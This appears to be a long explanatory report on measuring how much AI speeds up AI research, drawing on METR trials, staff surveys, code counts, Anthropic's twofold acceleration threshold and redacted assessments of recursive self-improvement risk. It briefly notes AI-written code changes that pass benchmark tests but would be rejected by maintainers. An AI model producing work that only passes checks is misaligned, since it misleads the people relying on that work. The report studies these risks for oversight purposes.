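Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving, at least about small decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

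Those were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A model making every decision would face both kinds, with no indication of which was which. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a real improvement on the same set of decisions.

How much this weakness matters depends on how AI companies make progress. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up AI development a great deal without ever choosing a good research question. The Decoder reports a possible example from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. The demonstration had no control group, but it involved a product that OpenAI released. Sol may be much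 better at applying known methods to a new model than at inventing new methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development requires open-ended research. If it requires little, their result is compatible with a large speedup. If every few months of incremental work depend on a person choosing a new direction, people would still determine how fast development goes.

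### What a 52-fold gain means

The 52-fold speedup depends mostly on how slow the program was to begin with, so Anthropic warns that it doesn't represent a real-world training speedup. AI companies' own training code leaves much less room for improvement because their engineers have already spent years making it efficient.

The 52-fold speedup also doesn't mean that Claude works 52 times faster than a person. Anthropic gives the time a person would need for a fourfold speedup, but not for a 52-fold one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a trial that measured time directly. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them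 about 1.8 times faster. The trial was a pilot and didn't compare either model with unaided work, but a difference in working hours is easier to relate to the pace of research than a difference in program speed.

Even if AI did do some of a company's research 52 times faster, the remaining work would hold back the whole. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup:

| Share of the work done 52 times faster | Speedup of all the work |
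|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |
| 98% | 26 times |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

Performance on benchmarks may also transfer poorly to a company's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolated from benchmark scores how long a task models should be able to complete with 80% success. The predicted tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The size of these ratios depends on the extrapolation, but other evidence also suggests poor transfer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two with the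 highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Anthropic gives every model the same starting code, so Mythos Preview didn't begin with the code that Opus 4 had improved. The rise from 3 to 52 therefore shows that the models got better at the task, but not whether one model's improvements helped produce the next model.

### Tests that could inform an estimate

A test would be more useful if it measured gains in algorithmic efficiency instead of benchmark points, because researchers could then use the results in the growth models. It would also help to repeat the test with larger models, because the method from Anthropic's weak-supervision project helped less with them.

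It would also count everything that went into the result, including failed attempts, human checking and experiment compute. Researchers could then give some agents ten times the thinking and others ten times the experiments to measure how well one can replace the other. This is the elasticity of substitution, which researchers couldn't determine from past spending data.

The tasks would have to represent the whole job. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way to track automation across AI research. O\*NET is an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. With a similar list for AI research and the time people spend on each task, researchers could weight a 52-fold speedup by how much of the work it affects and see which tasks no benchmark covers.

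The returns to research (r) are harder to measure because they describe how much efficiency rises when all the research ever done in a field doubles. Suppose a field has used a million GPU-hours. A project with 3,000 GPU-hours adds 0.3% to that total, and if r is 1.2, efficiency should rise by about 0.36% on average. Most projects would gain nothing and a few would gain a lot, so researchers would need many projects to estimate the average.

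OpenRSI, an early-stage research community, is building a benchmark in which agents try to improve on the recipes that people used in real model-development projects. One of its sample tasks uses almost 21,000 GPU-hours per run, about seven times what Epoch gave each agent. To observe a self-improvement loop, someone would still have to train a new model with the agents' best recipe, have that model work on the same problem from the improved starting point, and see whether the second gain was larger or smaller than the first.

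## Studies of how much AI speeds up researchers

Benchmarks measure what agents can do by themselves, but most AI research still involves people who use agents as tools. Researchers have tried to measure how much faster those people work by running randomised trials, surveying technical workers and counting the code that companies produce. The results range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold gain in autumn 2026, partly because models improved and partly because the studies measured different things.

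### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Early experiments found that AI saved programmers a lot of time, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Studies of real work measured output by the number of lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can raise without anyone getting more done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. The developers listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each job. Because the developers had chosen the jobs before the flip, AI couldn't influence what counted as a job.

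The developers worked on 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but it raised the time by 19%. After the study, they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the 19% slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years, so they needed less help than most people would. They mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Those models are now far out of date, so the result can't be used to estimate how current models affect developers' speed.

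Much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates, so the gap between belief and measurement still matters. The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast as without it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people who report a fourfold gain overestimate by the same factor, their actual gain is about 2.7-fold. But the size of the error could easily change as the tools improve and people get used to them.

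### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
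| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero. METR also considers these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that wouldn't let them use it for half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

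A trial can miss most of the speedup from AI if developers leave out a few jobs. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and two jobs that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total work from 56 hours to 19.2, so the developer works 2.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the two long jobs out of the trial, the measured speedup will be only 1.05 times.

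METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Other developers ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for current tools.

A reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample, but 12% on jobs that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers had the most reason to hold back these jobs, and no reanalysis can include the ones they never submitted.

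METR later compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 in a study where every participant had AI. This removed the main reason to refuse to take part, but it also meant the study could not compare AI-assisted work with unaided work.

### Speed, value and uplift

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much time AI saves on a fixed list of tasks. People with AI also choose different tasks, and when they do, reasonable measures of the speedup can differ greatly.

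Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week. She spends 36 hours on ordinary project work without AI and 4 hours getting an AI to build a tool for exploring data. Building the tool by hand would have taken 120 hours, but it is only as useful as 20 extra hours of ordinary work. She normally does the most important work first, so any work beyond her usual 40 hours' worth is half as valuable per hour.

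| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the job done with AI | 120 ÷ 4 | 30 times |
| Speed on everything done that week | (36 + 120) ÷ 40 | 3.9 times |
| Researcher uplift | (36 + 20) ÷ 40 | 1.4 times |
| Value of the week's output | (40 + 16 × ½) ÷ 40 | 1.2 times |

In a 40-hour week with AI, she does work that would take her 56 hours without it, so her researcher uplift is 1.4. The extra 16 hours of work are worth half as much per hour as the first 40, so the week's output is worth 1.2 times as much as usual. If someone asked how much faster AI makes her, she could honestly give any of the first three answers.

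Researcher uplift is the most useful of these for estimating the strength of a self-improvement loop, because it covers all of a researcher's work. It is also a demanding measure, since a tenfold uplift would help far more than hiring ten times as many people. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a tenfold uplift as a "time warp bubble" in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside.

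### What people say about their own work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. The median answers corresponded to 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it. The median answer to a separate question about speed was 3 times.

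The answers about months and fractions should have roughly matched, but they clearly differed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

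Respondents estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the first trial measured a slowdown at about the same time. The respondents and the trial participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right.

The higher, fourfold estimate from Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results. The staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model. Anthropic says the question covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on without AI. That should exclude extra jobs like the data tool in the example above, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the jobs they now do with AI, which would push their answers up. Anthropic accepts that many respondents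 may not have considered such subtleties.

The highest figure, an uplift of about 12 times, is more recent. It comes from informal self-reports by Anthropic staff who used internal models, cited in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. These reports are hard to weigh without knowing how many people made them or exactly what they were asked. Cotra takes them more seriously because they roughly agree with the uplift of about 10 times that she infers from Anthropic's measured progress.

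These three figures don't form a trend. METR's figure comes from asking a broad group of workers about value, while the other two concern Anthropic employees using models that were not yet public. The rise from 4 to 12 could reflect better models, a different question or a different group of staff.

In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticised Anthropic's use of a different staff survey, which asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used the survey as its main evidence that this model couldn't automate AI research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same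 answer as someone who thought it was zero.

In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, but did not contact the people who had given the lowest answer. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

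Most of these faults would make a model look less capable than it is, whereas the likely errors in the Mythos Preview poll would make the model look more useful. After its first trial, METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, a concern that applies to both surveys. It still agreed, based on other evidence, with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers, who may be better able to judge how much AI has changed their teams' output.

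### What a real fourfold uplift would imply

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested the fourfold figure by working out its consequences. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from the guess that algorithmic progress depends on researchers' speed to the power of 0.55 and on experiment compute to the power of 0.45. It then attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. If experiment compute doesn't change:

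progress speedup = ⅔ × (researcher uplift)^0.55 + ⅓

| Researcher uplift | Progress speedup |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.9 times |
| 40 times | 5.4 times |

Under Redwood's formula, a fourfold uplift would bring Anthropic close to doubling the pace of AI progress, which it treats as a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Yet Anthropic says in its system card that the actual acceleration is well short of a doubling, and estimates that a doubling would take about ten times the observed uplift, or roughly 40-fold. By the same formula, a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times faster. Either Anthropic uses a very different model of research, or the staff who answered "four" didn't mean that AI was as useful as working four times faster at everything.

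Redwood prefers the second explanation. It guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift is about 1.55, and believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the fourfold figure were correct, the post's author would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mostly because current models would already be more capable than they seem.

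The formula is uncertain. Redwood considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for researchers' speed somewhat plausible, and with these a fourfold uplift would multiply the rate of progress by 1.3 or 2.1. The argument is still a good reason not to take the poll literally. A true fourfold uplift would have been a very large change at the company, and Anthropic described much more modest progress. The estimate that each ECI point adds 9% to research productivity depends on the same poll, so it would also be lower if the poll overstates the uplift.

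### Counting code

Companies can count code without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

If each engineer now produces eight times as much code as in 2024 and AI writes exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. People who hand most of their coding to AI are unlikely to write more by hand than before. Anthropic says that the remainder includes automatically generated code, and that its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps. Its leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

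Even a correct count of lines would overstate the gain. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and in METR's first trial the tasks done with AI added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines. Engineers also use AI for work they would never have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists it among work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the fixes, though useful, don't mean the company saved four years of work.

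Redwood Research guessed that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have very low value. One reader objected that engineers remain responsible for the quality of what they merge. That is fair, but well-written code can still be unimportant. More code also takes more time to check, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

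One alternative is to estimate how long a person would have needed to produce the same work. METR (2026) had an AI model make these estimates for 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. When METR checked 34 of the estimates against people's, they typically agreed to within a factor of two or three. That is fairly good agreement for a single task. But if the model's errors mostly run in one direction, averaging over many tasks won't remove them, and the disagreement over how much AI speeds up researchers is itself about a factor of two.

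Epoch AI uses a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent. Three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, an individual contributor produced an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more. This method should be less sensitive to wordy code than a line count, but it still measures time instead of value.

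### What eight times as much code implies about uplift

A line count can still be informative when combined with a model of how people spend their time. In *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code probably does mean an uplift above 2. The simplest version of the argument assumes that AI helps only with coding and that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI:

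uplift = (increase in code)^(former share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is exactly 1. Kwa then varies σ and calculates, for each value, how much AI must have sped up coding to produce eight times as much code, assuming researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful.

| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
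|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code then requires a very large coding speedup from AI, which frees a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough. For values of σ near 1, the effects cancel exactly when code output rises by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

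The result depends much more on the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people what seemed reasonable. He is very unsure of the true share and says a fuller analysis should vary it. With σ at 1, a share of one third gives an uplift of exactly 2, and one quarter gives 1.7.

Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough central estimate from METR's first trial, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

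Kwa gives two other reasons the true figure could be below 2. Researchers may produce a lot of barely useful code, such as a program that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. They may also spend too much time coding because it has become more fun. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and his central estimate is about 2.5. He points out that output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, so wordier code probably explains little of the rise.

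Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks this is too much to conclude from one metric. He suggests that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines for the same work and that about half of the code might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Redwood's guess. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by measuring how researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

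Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI doesn't speed up any of a researcher's work other than coding. If AI made that other work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Under the same formula, a twelvefold uplift from coding alone would require 144 times as much code. If the reports from autumn 2026 are accurate, AI must therefore be making Anthropic's researchers much faster at planning experiments and interpreting results, as well as at writing code.

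## The measured pace of AI progress

Surveys and trials measure how much AI helps researchers. Another approach is to measure whether finished models are improving faster than they used to. This doesn't depend on researchers' impressions of their own productivity, and it counts only research that led to a better model. But models can improve faster for many reasons besides AI's help.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

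The most thorough measurement of this kind is the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on data the company supplied.

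METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
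|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers chance variation within one method, while the wider range comes from changing the method. At 1.1 times the old pace, a year brings about 13 months of earlier progress, which is hardly an acceleration. At 2.9 times, it brings almost three years' worth. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, which allows for much of this range.

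METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 is too low. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

METR also guesses that AI's help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

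According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but one could still appear later. For example, if labour can partly replace experiment compute, a shortage of compute might not slow research much until AI labour has grown many times over.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

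The redactions cover the parts of the argument that matter most for recursive self-improvement. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted version, says the redactions removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but can't check METR's account of what caused it or whether it can continue.

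Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That is plausible, because METR found the hidden evidence more informative than the benchmark scores. But METR also says that much of this evidence can be interpreted in several ways, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions.

More outsiders may soon see such evidence. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If they independently reached similar conclusions, readers would have more reason to trust the 80% figure, even if its data stayed secret.

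### Anthropic's twofold threshold

A doubling matters partly because Anthropic has made it a formal threshold. As Cotra describes the company's safety policy of July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

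This threshold can be met long before AI does all the research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

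According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought describing the speedup as about twofold would have been more informative than saying it was below two.

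METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day as its larger assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic later wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold. Cotra thinks it has already met it. The AECI estimate can't settle the question because its confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes two. Whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1 matters for the company's policy, but it has almost no effect on an estimate of how far self-improvement could go.

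### What the public record shows

Epoch AI's public index measures the whole industry. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Epoch described the new record as above trend, but one record is weak evidence of how fast scores will rise next year.

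Doubling the yearly gain in points on this scale squares the yearly growth factor in effective compute. A tenfold increase in training computation goes with a gain of about 15 points, so 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 8.6-fold a year, and 28 points a year corresponds to about 74-fold.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public scores of Anthropic's models, taken alone, could also reflect a single jump in capability, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise steady progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

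Public records of discoveries are another source of evidence besides benchmarks. In a note METR published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. A discovery is harder to fake than a benchmark score because the flaw, proof or algorithm either works or doesn't. But a faster rate may only mean that more people are using models to search. Most discoveries also don't help build the next model, so an increase can show that AI has become more useful without showing that the self-improvement loop has become stronger.

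Records of discoveries are also very uneven. A chart of the matrix multiplication exponent would show decades of slow progress, a sudden fall in October 2026, and no change after that, because the new value is the lowest possible.

Pretraining loss is another way to check the pace of progress. It measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, so lower is better, and Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures in November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss can show faster progress in pretraining even when benchmarks are saturated or developers have tuned their models to them. But it doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning, including much of the recent progress in coding.

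### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers about ten times faster. The estimate has three steps, each of which depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

**Software is only part of progress.** Effective compute also grows because companies use more training computation, and Cotra assumes that AI doesn't speed up that part. Software must then speed up by more than a factor of two to double the total. If software supplied a share s of the earlier progress:

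overall pace = s × software speedup + (1 − s)

For the overall pace of progress to double, software progress must speed up by a factor of (1 + s) ÷ s, where s is software's share of progress before the speedup. This factor is 2.5 if software supplied two-thirds of progress, and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra also gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

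**Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that AI raises only the labour. Software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. This calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is exactly 1, but nobody has measured σ reliably.

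Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about tenfold. She calls it very uncertain, but notes that it roughly agrees with the twelvefold uplift Anthropic staff have informally reported.

The next table leaves out this last step. It starts with a software speedup of 2.5 and equal exponents for labour and compute, then changes one assumption at a time.

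| Assumption changed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 times |
| Software supplied half of earlier progress | 9 times |
| Software supplied nine-tenths of earlier progress | 4.5 times |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.3 | 21 times |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 4.8 times |
| The overall pace rose 1.4 times, not 2 | 2.6 times |
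| Experiment compute rose as much as labour | 2.5 times |
| σ is 0.5 | no uplift is enough |

In the last row, unlimited labour can at most double software progress, so it cannot produce a speedup of 2.5. If the measured doubling is real, either σ is higher than in that row or something besides labour contributed.

The third step can change the answer even more. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year, r is 1 and research effort isn't subject to crowding (λ = 1). After three months at 2.5 times the usual pace, efficiency is about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. To sustain that pace, research effort must then be 1.5 times as high, which takes about 2.3 times as much labour, so the required uplift rises from 6.3 to 14. It reaches 32 after six months and about 170 after a year. If r is 2, the required uplift is 9 after three months, 14 after six months and 32 after a year.

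Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift near 170. This is a reason to doubt that AI labour alone produced the year's acceleration, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The simple model's assumption about how quickly ideas run out may also be wrong.

Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress vary widely. Kwa puts it at about 3.5, Redwood's formula gives 5.3, and Anthropic's April estimate was about 40. Other reasonable assumptions would therefore have put Cotra's tenfold figure well below or well above the staff's twelvefold one, so their agreement is weak support for either.

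### Could the acceleration have other explanations?

Saturated benchmarks weaken any estimate based on test scores. Once models get nearly everything on a test right, their scores can barely rise, which would normally make progress look slower than it is. Saturation also leaves fewer tests on which the best models score differently, so the latest scores depend heavily on a few hard benchmarks and could be too high or too low. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

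A bigger problem is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers. In a March 2026 note, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the coding benchmark. METR's conclusion about Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, so this isn't an error in the assessment, but the pace of progress on open-ended research could have risen much less.

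The baseline could also be misleadingly low. If Anthropic's models gained 11 points a year before October 2025 because of a few disappointing releases, when 14 would have been normal, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to 1.5. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement at the frontier nearly doubled in 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it mostly covers a period when the industry was already progressing fast by historical standards.

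The commenter Popst argues from the same finding that the pace can double without AI's help. He doubts that AI sped up researchers at all before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex came out in autumn 2025, which would put the 2024 acceleration at least 18 months before AI coding help mattered. He suggests that companies have been rapidly scaling up methods that started from a very low base and will soon become expensive to scale further.

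Reinforcement learning shows how this could work. Suppose it takes up 1% of the computation used to train a model. Using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%, but another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by more than five. Progress would be fast while each increase added little to the total, and would then slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but a shift in how the company used its compute could still explain it.

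*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that Anthropic credited AI with little of the research behind Mythos Preview. It speculates that Anthropic trained the model with about 10²⁷ operations, which would be in line with the industry's long-term trend but possibly above Anthropic's own. If it was above Anthropic's trend, the jump in progress might be temporary. Todd also warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point that might reflect an unsustainable increase in compute.

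The low reported training compute of Anthropic's 2026 models makes this explanation less likely for the group as a whole, though Mythos could still be an exception. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many of the models took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

**Research compute** is harder to dismiss. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

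Tadepalli uses Redwood's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute has an exponent of 0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve this, because research compute is a different input. AI could still have caused the past year's acceleration if its help was the reason Anthropic bought more compute. But a software-only loop would have to run on a fixed stock of chips, so it would be weaker than the measured doubling suggests.

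Anthropic's financial interests are another reason for caution. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company, which also chose what to redact, had an obvious reason to want investors to think its technology was improving quickly.

Anthropic also has reason to understate the acceleration, because a higher figure would put the company over its own safety threshold. Its public statement in August was more reassuring than the private version, which is hard to explain as hype. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although Anthropic let it use Claude models for free. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. This doesn't show that the data are right, but it makes deliberate exaggeration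 a weaker objection than errors in the benchmarks or the baseline.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

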